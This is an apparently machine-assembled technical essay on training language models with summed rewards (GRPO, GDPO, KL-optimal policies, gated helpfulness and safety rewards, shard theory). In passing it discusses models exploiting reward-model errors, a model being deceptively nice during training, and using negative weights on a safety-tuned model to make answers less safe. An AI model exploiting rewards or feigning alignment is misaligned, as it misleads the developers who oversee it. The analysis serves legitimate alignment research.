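*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the general formula while studying answer-checkers that sometimes reverse their verdicts. Under this formula, two opposite advantages of size |A| add up to −|A| times the distance between the ratio and the interval. The same appendix also points out that Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each gradient according to earlier ones, so the parameter changes may not add exactly even when the gradients do.

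Clipping matters less than the division for most of the argument, because a program that takes one step per batch never reaches the clipping limits. Clipping does matter for methods that give each component its own clipped loss, a possibility that comes up again with Safe RLHF.

### GDPO: normalise first, then add

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA showed in *GDPO* that dividing by the spread can hide differences in total reward. They consider two responses to a prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. If one response meets neither criterion, the other therefore gets the same advantage for meeting both as for meeting one.

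Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations. For each component, the program subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It adds the results, using weights if the developer wants them, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Leaving out that last step, which doesn't merge or separate any cases, the methods compare as follows:

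| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |

GDPO separates the last case from the others, but that distinction is between totals, and GRPO loses it when it divides by the group's standard deviation, not when it adds the rewards. The erasure argument concerns responses with equal totals and different components. In the table, two responses that each total 1 get zero advantage under both methods, even if one met only the first criterion and the other only the second.

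Liu, Dong and colleagues do claim that GDPO can recover such differences. Their example has three responses, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, whereas GDPO, they write, would give non-zero advantages. With equal weights, that appears to be wrong. Normalising the rewards separately gives

first reward: (0.577, 0.577, −1.155); second reward: (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155)

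and the two rows add up to zero for every response. The second reward is always one minus the first, so their normalised scores are exact opposites. The later rescaling doesn't help, because it leaves these zeros at zero. Unequal weights would produce non-zero advantages, but they would do so under GRPO as well.

GDPO can sometimes give different advantages to responses with equal totals. Suppose that four responses score (1, 0, 0, 0) on one reward and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the other, so that the first three all have a total of 1. GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of 0.5, while GDPO gives the first 0.634 and the next two 0.366. GDPO's values differ because only one response met the first criterion and two met the second, so the rewards have different spreads. If the scores on the two rewards were swapped, the advantages would stay the same. GDPO's advantages therefore depend on how each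 component varies within the group, but they don't identify which component is which.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO's average update is again a weighted sum of component updates, if the averages and spreads are treated as fixed. On each prompt, a component's weight is its chosen weight divided by its spread on that prompt. So GDPO restores a form of additivity, but with weights that differ from prompt to prompt.

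### What GDPO changed in trained models

The NVIDIA experiments used rewards other than helpfulness and safety. In the first set, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for using the right format. Over five runs with each method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.66% of the time with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.20% under GRPO to 40.87%, and correct formatting from 81.64% to 82.23%.

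Even when an update is exactly additive, a component of the reward can have no visible effect on what the policy learns. Liu, Dong and colleagues made the update additive by removing GRPO's division, and the smaller model reached 29.26% accuracy and never used the correct format. One possible reason is that correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. When all the responses in a group were about equally correct, GRPO's division would have enlarged the differences in format, and without it those differences produced only small updates.

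In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on the AIME competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with GDPO | Over the limit with GRPO | Over the limit with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
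| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, the models exceeded the limit on 71% to 92% of these problems. Both methods made them far more concise but somewhat less accurate, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. GDPO didn't score higher in every case. On the easier MATH problems, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.9% with GDPO and 94.1% with GRPO.

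The coding results were similar. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO raised the pass rate on the CodeContests problems from 63.2% to 65.8%. After Liu, Dong and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, both methods had a pass rate of 65.6%, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors (2.5% against 3.9%) and exceeded the length limit less often (15.8% against 19.3%).

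Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether a component's weight controls its influence. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model went over the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They think this is because length is much easier to learn than correctness. A developer therefore can't tell from a component's weight in the sum how strongly it influences the policy. The researchers had more success with a gate that rewards brevity only in correct answers.

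### Proofs, measurements and problems since GDPO

Several groups have taken up the idea. In the same month as GDPO, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposed the same normalisation because a format reward that a model learns quickly can mask its accuracy reward.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that the collapse also affects scores that vary continuously. The team trained image-captioning models at Apple with rewards for correctness, coverage and good language. If the other responses' scores stay fixed, GRPO gives a caption the same advantage for every combination of its three scores that has the same total. Separate normalisation can distinguish between those combinations, but it must give some others the same advantage, because no continuous formula can turn every pair of scores into a different single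 number.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, measured such coincidences during training. Their models generate several tokens at once and were rewarded for accuracy and speed. They define a collapse ratio, the share of same-prompt response pairs whose advantages are almost equal, and report that separate normalisation lowered it substantially. This is good evidence that the method produces fewer ties, but not that the policy learned to distinguish accuracy from speed, since two responses can get different advantages for reasons unrelated to which component was high.

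GDPO's remedy also leaves the cancellations in place. As Liang and colleagues note, it remains an implicit way of weighting the components. GD²PO responds by discarding responses on which the components disagree. Its strict version drops every response with advantages of opposite sign. A softer version computes

|w₁A₁ + w₂A₂| / (|w₁A₁| + |w₂A₂|)

which is 1 when the components agree and 0 when they cancel, and drops responses below a threshold.

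In the follow-up closest to the case of helpfulness and safety, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained two models on everyday instructions with a usefulness reward and a harmlessness reward, then scored them on three sets of prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the overall average was 5.425 with GRPO, 5.600 with GDPO and 5.703 with the strict filter. For Llama 3.2-3B, it was 5.756, 5.760 and 5.808. GDPO barely changed the Llama model's average, but usefulness rose and harmlessness fell on all three sets. Because the same reward models supplied both the training signal and the scores, higher scores could partly reflect responses that exploit those models' errors.

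The filter improves the scores but doesn't recover the information lost when the components cancel. In the serial-killer example, the refusal is worse than average on helpfulness and better on safety, while the full answer is better on helpfulness and worse on safety. The strict filter would discard both, so the policy would learn nothing from comparing them. In general, the policy learns from responses that are better on both components or worse on both, and these do the least to teach it to treat the components separately.

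Separate normalisation can, however, amplify noise. Once a model has mastered one component, the remaining differences in that component's scores may be mostly noise, and dividing by their small spread makes them as large as real differences in other components. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fluctuations of 0.05 become 1.41 and reverse the order of two responses. In the paper's tool-calling tests, GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% against 32.55%) but lost with a 3-billion-parameter model (35.58% against 36.27%). Giving less weight to components with little relative variation raised GDPO's result on the larger model to 36.62%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports, in its training logs, that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a gated reward. This is weak evidence against the method, because one variant crashed or became unstable and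 another ran out of memory.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct a different kind of mixing, which occurs when two rewards tend to rise together and their sum counts the shared variation twice. Their method removes the correlation before adding, so the chosen weights apply to the uncorrelated parts. With three or four rewards, it achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by just under 4%, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

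Removing the correlation can also turn a reward into a penalty. With weights a and b, where a is larger, the smaller weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In a mathematics task, Olaleye and colleagues gave accuracy a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, so the threshold was 0.55. The correlation was about 0.98, and the effective weights on the normalised rewards were 2.94 and −2.01. During training, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the policy learned to avoid the format the developers had meant to reward.

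## What the best policy for a summed reward contains

Each update for a summed reward splits into one part per component. The easiest way to find out whether the finished policy splits the same way is to work out which policy completely successful training would produce. With a KL penalty, each prompt has exactly one best policy, which has a simple formula.

### The optimum and its factors

For a given prompt, training maximises

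Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all responses y. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to be maximised becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, which also shows that any other policy scores lower than π* by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

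If the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential of the sum is a product of exponentials:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w_H r_H(y)/β) × exp(w_S r_S(y)/β) / Z

The best policy is therefore the reference policy multiplied by one factor for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose a borderline request has three possible responses, β is 1 and both weights are 1:

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
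|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety score | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reference × exp(total) | 0.500 | 1.345 | 0.544 |
| Best policy for the total | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Best policy for helpfulness alone | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Best policy for safety alone | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The partial answer ranks second under either component alone and first under the total. It resembles the hedged reply to the fireworks question, but it results from simple multiplication, not from conflicting aims.

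Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. The log-odds of the partial answer against the full answer rise by 1.5 relative to the reference policy, with helpfulness contributing −1 and safety +2.5. The optimal policy therefore meets the definition of additive inheritance exactly, with f_H = w_H r_H/β and f_S = w_S r_S/β.

When the weights add up to 1, the optimum is also the weighted geometric mean of the policies that would be best for each component alone, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

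π*(y) ∝ π_H(y)^w_H × π_S(y)^w_S

This works because each single-component optimum contains the reference policy once and the exponents sum to 1, so the product also contains it once. With weights of one half, the table's last two rows combine to about 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23. With weights of 1, the product contains the reference policy twice, so we have to divide by it once, which gives back 0.21, 0.56 and 0.23.

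### Combining separately trained policies

The geometric mean suggests a way to get the effect of a summed reward without training on one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the predictions of models that were each tuned for a single objective. For each next token, the method raises each model's probability to that model's weight and multiplies the results, which is the same as adding the models' weighted logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities). Changing the balance between objectives then requires only new values for these weights.

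In one experiment, Shi and colleagues tuned copies of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, combining the copies by multiplying their probabilities earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. The combination did worse than training on the summed reward when the objectives were harmlessness and humour, though training on the sum requires a new run for each set of weights. Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging parameters can miss the optimum under a KL penalty.

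They also tried negative weights when combining a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for harmlessness. Using only the helpfulness model gave average scores of 7.28 for helpfulness and −8.26 for harmlessness. With weights of 4 on the helpfulness model and −3 on the harmlessness model, helpfulness rose to 8.68 and harmlessness fell to −13.78. They conclude that a model tuned for a reward has also learned what the opposite reward would favour. If so, safety tuning can be used to make answers less safe, at least when it is done in a separate model.

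The method only approximates the formula. The geometric mean applies to whole responses, while the program rescales the probabilities at every token without accounting for the tokens that follow. The single-objective models are also not exactly optimal. If their log-probabilities are off by at most L, the combination loses at most 2e^C × L, where C limits how far the models have moved from the reference policy. For C = 3 that is about 40L, so the guarantee is weak unless the models have stayed close to the reference policy.

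Later systems use the same product. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* trains one network with a different learned prefix for each reward. It also trains a prefix for responses that fail on any of the rewards, and subtracts that prefix's logits. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Liang and colleagues report 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness on everyday instructions, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for training on the sum. The gain on a set of safety prompts was much smaller (an average of 5.61 compared with 5.57). In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) skip training. They prompt one model separately with each preference, treat the resulting change in its token probabilities as a stand-in for a reward, and shift weight toward neglected preferences as the model writes the response. With this method, Qwen3-8B satisfied all of a user's preferences 75% of the time, compared with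 70% when the prompt just listed them. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) derives a similar combination for diffusion models.

In all these systems, the components stay separate because engineers keep them separate, so the factors in the formula are not evidence that a single network trained on the sum would do the same.

### Other splits with the same optimum

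There is a more basic objection to reading the two factors as inherited components. As with the "style" and "content" models, only the total matters, so any function f of the response can move from the safety term to the helpfulness term without changing the optimum. In the example, f could be −3 for the full answer, 0 for the partial answer and 2 for the refusal:

| Split | First component (full, partial, refusal) | Second component | Total |
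|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers' | 2, 1, 0 | −2, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1.5, 1 |
| Everything in one | 0, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 1 |
| Preferences reversed | −1, 1, 2 | 1, 0.5, −1 | 0, 1.5, 1 |

In the last row, the "helpfulness" component gives its highest score to the refusal, and the "safety" component gives its highest score to the full answer. The optimum is still 0.21, 0.56 and 0.23.

Someone with access to both the optimal policy and the reference policy could recover each response's total reward up to a constant, but not its components. The log ratios of the two policies' probabilities are −0.87, 0.63 and 0.13, which are the three totals minus 0.87. The constant can't be recovered because adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change the optimal policy.

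Additive inheritance requires f_H to depend only on the helpfulness score. That restriction has no effect here because the three responses have different helpfulness scores, so any function of the response is also a function of its helpfulness score. The restriction matters only when some responses share a helpfulness score but differ in safety, or share a safety score but differ in helpfulness.

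### When the features fix the split

That points to a reply. Suppose helpfulness depends only on one set of features, u, and safety only on another, v, and that every combination of the two occurs. If two splits give the same totals, then

h(u) + s(v) = h′(u) + s′(v), and so h(u) − h′(u) = s′(v) − s(v)

The right-hand side does not change with u, so the left-hand side cannot either, and both sides are constant. The components can therefore differ only by a number added to one and subtracted from the other, which does not affect any comparison between responses.

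In the earlier example with steps and warnings, moving half of the point given for a warning into helpfulness would make helpfulness depend on warnings. Three of the four kinds of answer are enough to determine the split, and the fourth can then be used to test whether such a split exists.

The reply is correct, but it needs someone to say which features belong to which component, and it fails for features that belong to both. If technical detail affects both scores, any function of the amount of detail can move from one component to the other. That is a serious limitation, because requests on which helpfulness and safety conflict are mostly requests on which the same content raises one score and lowers the other. In the three-response example, a single feature, how much of the question gets answered, drives both. (Whether a network would learn two features separately, even when they do vary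 independently, is a question about learning that the optimum can't answer.)

### Rewards that add up to a logical "and"

A plain sum allows a very high score on one component to make up for a terrible score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by transforming each score before adding:

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

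Here r_ref is the score of a good-enough reference response to the same prompt. Under the usual model of comparisons, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that an annotator prefers y to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these chances for helpfulness and safety is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the two judgements are independent given y, the product is the chance that y is good on both.

At β = 1, the optimal policy is equivalent to sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping only those that pass two judges. One judge decides whether a response is helpful enough, and the other decides whether it is safe enough.

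Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each property with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would favour neither response. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced response's probability, relative to the other's, by about 1.8.

The plain sum and the transformed sum can lead to very different probabilities. In the three-response example, with both reference scores set to 0, the transformed sum gives probabilities of 20%, 52% and 28%, close to those for the plain sum. But if the full answer's helpfulness rises from 2 to 6 while its safety stays at −2, its probability rises from 21% to 94% under the plain sum and only from 20% to 22% under the transformed sum. The transformed sum changes little because the answer was already very likely to count as helpful and is still unlikely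 to count as safe.

The transformed sum falls between a plain sum and a gate. Far below the reference score, log σ is nearly a straight line, so safety counts as it would in a plain sum. Far above it, log σ is nearly flat, so extra safety adds almost nothing to the reward, as with a threshold. A gate can make helpfulness irrelevant when a response is unsafe, but under the transformed sum a given gain in helpfulness adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the safety score. The optimal policy therefore still has additive inheritance.

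The engineers' choice of split affects the result here, unlike with a plain sum. If they had transformed the reversed scores, (−1, 1, 2) and (1, 0.5, −1), the optimum would have been about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17. An observer who saw only the policy still couldn't tell which split had produced it, because the transformed terms can be redivided in any number of ways.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores, and the responses tended to have more balanced scores on the two components. Part of the gain came from less exploitation of the reward models, since capping the reward removes the incentive to pile up lists or advice to see a professional.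 For policies that stayed close to the starting model, where there is little exploitation, they attribute the gain mainly to the transformed sum acting as an "and", which favors responses that do well on both components. That seems reasonable, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects directly.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that falls between a sum and a gate. It sets the weights as the model generates text, choosing those that make the policy score worst, so the objectives on which the policy does badly get more weight. When the KL penalty dominates, the weights stay spread out, as in an ordinary sum, but when reward dominates, most of the weight falls on one objective, which is close to a gate.

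### How far training falls short

Training may never reach the optimal policy described above. One way to check is to compute the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) for several responses to one prompt. At the optimum, this value is the same for every response (0.87 in the example). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on this condition.

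*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often preference-trained models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. Many leading models of the time scored 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal optimum.

Some training programs don't optimize for the policy that the formula gives. Programs have to estimate the KL penalty from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares four common ways of doing so. Only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. The version that GRPO made popular does not, although training with it was stable in the paper's tests. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it amounts to having no penalty. Models trained with the correct gradient did better on mathematics problems and on science questions outside the training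 material.

The optimum also gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, because an exponential is never zero, but trained policies do lose some of these responses. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β sharply reduced the divergence that training penalises. The divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when a policy has stopped producing responses the reference policy would give, fell much more slowly.

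Dymetman offers an explanation that applies to pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose three of five responses are correct, and the network can't represent the optimum exactly. One policy it can represent keeps the correct responses in nearly the right proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single response and is correct 98% of the time. If β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective, although it is much further from the ideal distribution. After such a collapse, two equally rewarded responses can have very different probabilities, so the log-odds no longer reflect the scores.

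Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the factors disappear. In the example, that response is the partial answer. Raising the full answer's helpfulness from 2 to 3 would not change the policy, because its total would be only 1, still below the partial answer's. The components affect the policy on that prompt only through which response has the highest total. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty, so the additive formula is a poor guide to what those models contain.

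### What reward leaves open about motivation

Even a policy that reached the optimum exactly could have any of several kinds of motivation. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward determines a model's motives even less than it determines the model's actions. Reward doesn't fully determine actions, since a clean program and a brittle hack that passes the same tests earn the same reward. Many different motives could then produce any given set of well-rewarded actions. A model that is being nice and a model that is being deceptively nice behave identically in training, so there is almost no way for reward to favour one over the other.

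The post uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that help cause its behaviour and stay partly the same across situations. It makes no claim about feelings. It is mainly about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and mostly sets RLHF aside, but the argument about reward applies to both. The formula for the optimum gives the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. It does not specify what produces those probabilities, or what they would be for prompts not used in training.

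This problem is different from the choice of split. The three splits in the table all describe the same policy, and there may be no fact about which is right. Two models with different motives are actually different, and they may act differently as soon as they are in a new situation.

A network's starting point and the wording of the prompts can favour one motive over another even when the reward doesn't, because the update depends on what the network was computing when it wrote a response. So the argument doesn't show that training picks motives at random. The post itself relies on this dependence when it cites experiments in which instructions added during training changed how a model generalised while its behaviour on the training tasks stayed the same. It also concedes that none of the evidence isolates motives from other influences, and that talking about motives might add nothing to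 an explanation of actions.

For a summed reward, one policy might have two separate drives, one to be useful and one to prevent harm, while another might have only a drive to give replies that annotators approve of. Both could assign probabilities of 0.21, 0.56 and 0.23 to the three possible replies to the borderline request. They would be more likely to differ on a task where preventing harm required something that annotators had never been asked to judge.

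## When the components respond to different features of the input

When each component of a total reward depends on its own features, there is only one sensible way to split the total. Prompts often have such features. Helpfulness depends a good deal on whether there is a clear task, and safety on whether the content is dangerous. The main argument for inheritance is that a policy could learn a separate response to each feature and so inherit both components without ever receiving separate scores. A policy small enough to solve by hand shows what this argument depends on.

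### A policy with two features

Suppose a policy can only comply or refuse. For each prompt, u is 1 if there is a clear task and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the content is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of complying are

z = a·u + b·v

so a and b are the only parameters. Complying earns u for helpfulness and −2v for safety, and refusing earns nothing. The reference policy complies half the time on every prompt, and β is 1.

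With these settings, the best log-odds equal the difference in reward between complying and refusing, which is u − 2v. So the best weights are a = 1 and b = −2, the same numbers that define the components. Training moves toward them because the slope of the objective with respect to z, for one prompt, is

p(1 − p)(r − z)

where p is the chance of complying and r is the total reward for it. Prompts with only a task move a toward 1, and prompts with only dangerous content move b toward −2. Prompts with both move the sum of the weights toward −1, which fits. As with steps and warnings, totals alone are enough to give each component its own weight.

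The components can merge if the two features always occur together in training, so that every prompt has both or neither. Complying with a prompt that has both earns −1, so any weights that add up to −1 are equally good. If a and b start at zero, every update changes them by the same amount, and they finish at −0.5 each. The policy still behaves perfectly on its training prompts, but it refuses 62% of harmless tasks, the kind of mistake Llama 2 sometimes made. It also complies with 38% of dangerous prompts that contain no clear task, whereas the reward would favour 12%.

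The even split depends on how strongly the policy represents each feature. If dangerous content were represented by a 2 instead of a 1, its weight would get updates twice as large, and each unit of weight would have twice the effect on the log-odds. Dangerous content would then account for −0.8 of the change in log-odds and the task for −0.2.

A language model also doesn't start from zero. Suppose the reference policy already leaned toward clear tasks and away from danger, with weights of 1.5 and −1.5. Training on prompts where the features always occur together would again lower each weight by 0.5, to 1 and −2. The separation between the weights would come from the reference policy, since the reward changed both equally, but someone who examined only the finished policy would think it had inherited both components perfectly. This suggests that pretraining may account for much of the separation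 between the components.

### How often the features have to come apart

If even a few training prompts have one feature without the other, a = 1 and b = −2 become the only best weights. But only those prompts change the difference between a and b, so when they are rare the weights separate slowly. The merged policy falls short of the best policy by about 0.25 on an average prompt that separates the features, and by nothing on the others. If 1% of prompts separate them, the average shortfall is only 0.0025, and a training run that stops slightly early may never remove it.

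Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They consider an intended goal and a proxy goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training situations. Returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose return falls short of the best achievable by no more than a set tolerance. If the share of situations in which the goals differ is no larger than that tolerance, then training can accept some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere.

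Their experiments put a mouse in computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching cheese. When the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to head for the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. When the cheese was usually in a dish, moving it out of the dish in 1% of the mazes was enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese instead of the dish. In an earlier experiment with a different game, CoinRun, no more than 2% was needed. So there is no general threshold, and a developer can't conclude that a policy will learn to tell the features apart just because some training prompts separate them.

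Searching for inputs that separate the goals helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained with an adversary that favours mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. With all versions of this method, the mouse sought the cheese in the corner mazes when only 1% of the underlying mazes separated the goals. The counterpart in safety training would be to look for harmless prompts that the policy refuses and dangerous ones that it answers. However, the method relies on the reward being accurate in these rare cases, and reward models trained mostly on typical prompts may not be.

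### What a gate adds

Replace the sum with a gate: complying earns −2 if the content is dangerous, and otherwise earns u. The best log-odds are now 1 for a harmless task, −2 for dangerous content alone and −2 for a dangerous task. No choice of a and b gives all three, because weights that fit the first two give −1 for the dangerous task. The policy needs an interaction term, which operates only when both features are present:

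z = u − 2v − uv

The table shows how often each policy complies.

| Prompt | Sum, features vary separately | Sum, features always together | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clear task only | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| Dangerous content only | 12% | 38% | 12% |
| Both | 27% | 27% | 12% |

The gated policy contains two feature-conditioned sub-policies, which are parts of its behaviour that operate only when the input has certain features. It responds to usefulness on harmless prompts and almost always refuses dangerous ones, whatever the task.

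A gated reward doesn't guarantee a gated policy, because a policy that can't represent the interaction would learn a compromise. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the best weights are about 0.83 for a clear task and −2.54 for danger. That policy complies with 7% of dangerous prompts without a clear task and 15% of those with one, although the gated reward is the same for both.

This gives a way to tell whether a policy behaves like a sum or a gate. If complying with a dangerous prompt becomes more useful while the danger stays the same, the log-odds of complying rise from −2 to −1 under the sum but stay at −2 under the gate. The gap grows as usefulness increases. At u = 5, the summed policy complies with a dangerous request 95% of the time, while the gated policy still complies 12% of the time.

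*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result in an evolutionary model, where the environment copies agents whose actions it rewards and discards the others. Each agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If an agent gives the two fixed weights, and the task's weight is positive, its chance of breaking the rule approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where the environment never rewards breaking the rule.

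Their numerical example contains a gate. The environment trades the task off against the rule when the stakes for conduct (how serious it is to break the rule) are below 2, and never rewards the task when they are 2 or more. The best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With conduct stakes of 2.5, an agent with those weights breaks the rule more often than not once the task's stakes exceed 3.4. An agent that learned each situation separately broke the rule about 0.7% of the time in such cases, and the rate did not rise with the task's stakes over the range it had experienced.

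Anyone applying this test to a language model has to measure log-odds, or at least small probabilities. If danger had a weight of −8 instead of −2, a clear task would raise the chance of complying from about 0.03% to 0.09%. An experimenter who counted refusals in a few hundred samples would see no change and might report that the policy was gated when it was actually a sum. The test also needs harmless prompts as a control, since a policy that ignored usefulness everywhere would look gated too. As with any test of inheritance, the experimenter should also compare the results with the reference policy's.

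### What reward strengthens

The small policy started with a parameter for each feature. A real network must be able to detect danger before training can teach it to refuse in response. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as strengthening computations inside a network, and gives the example of someone who enjoys a pizza with friends. The thoughts that led to the pizza, about the friends, the nearby shop and the slice on the table, become more likely to recur in similar situations. The person would come to pursue reward itself only if thoughts about reward had led to the pizza.

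The post concludes that trained agents will not usually have reward as their main goal, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening computations than as a statement of how good each outcome is. If that is right, someone examining a policy should look for dispositions that tended to raise the total reward, each tied to the circumstances in which it did so, rather than for a copy of the safety score.

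According to the post, training that selects policies for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness, and they didn't come to pursue fitness itself. The common objection that selection for high reward must produce policies that want reward is therefore invalid, but how often reward-seeking arises remains an open question.

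In a note added to the post in 2025, the author says the original argument overlooked pretraining, which could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The author adds that RLHF may well reinforce those thoughts. That would weaken the case for separate components, because a model that already predicts what annotators will like could use that prediction both to write useful answers and to refuse dangerous requests. Both reward components would then strengthen the same computation.

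Shard theory extends the account to how values form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner call a shard a set of context-triggered computations that similar past reinforcement built up. The overview *Shard Theory* gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers reinforcement, which strengthens the computations that just ran in his brain, including the one that made him reach for a bright red disk. The next time he sees a red disk, that computation is more likely to run. It can later link with others, such as one that makes him cry until someone brings the lollipop closer.

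The theory predicts that an agent trained this way will acquire many stand-ins for reward, because training strengthens anything the network can represent that brings in a little extra reward. The rival predictions are that the agent acquires a single stand-in more or less at random, or that it pursues reward itself. The theory also holds that more capable shards negotiate. For example, someone may turn down an offer from a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there, which the theory explains as the person's other values acting together against one that the school would strengthen. The overview says the theory will probably not succeed.

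For a summed reward, shard theory predicts something like the two weights, with clear tasks triggering an influence toward helping and dangerous content triggering an influence toward refusing. But the theory doesn't require one shard per reward model. Two components that depend on the same feature could produce one shard, and one component that depends on several features could produce several.

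### A network trained to find cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such influences in a network with 3.5 million parameters. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so cheese and corner were correlated, much as u and v were in the merged case.

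When the cheese was away from the corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places divide at some square. They predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and that square. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The choice therefore depends partly on the layout, but the three distances leave much of it unexplained.

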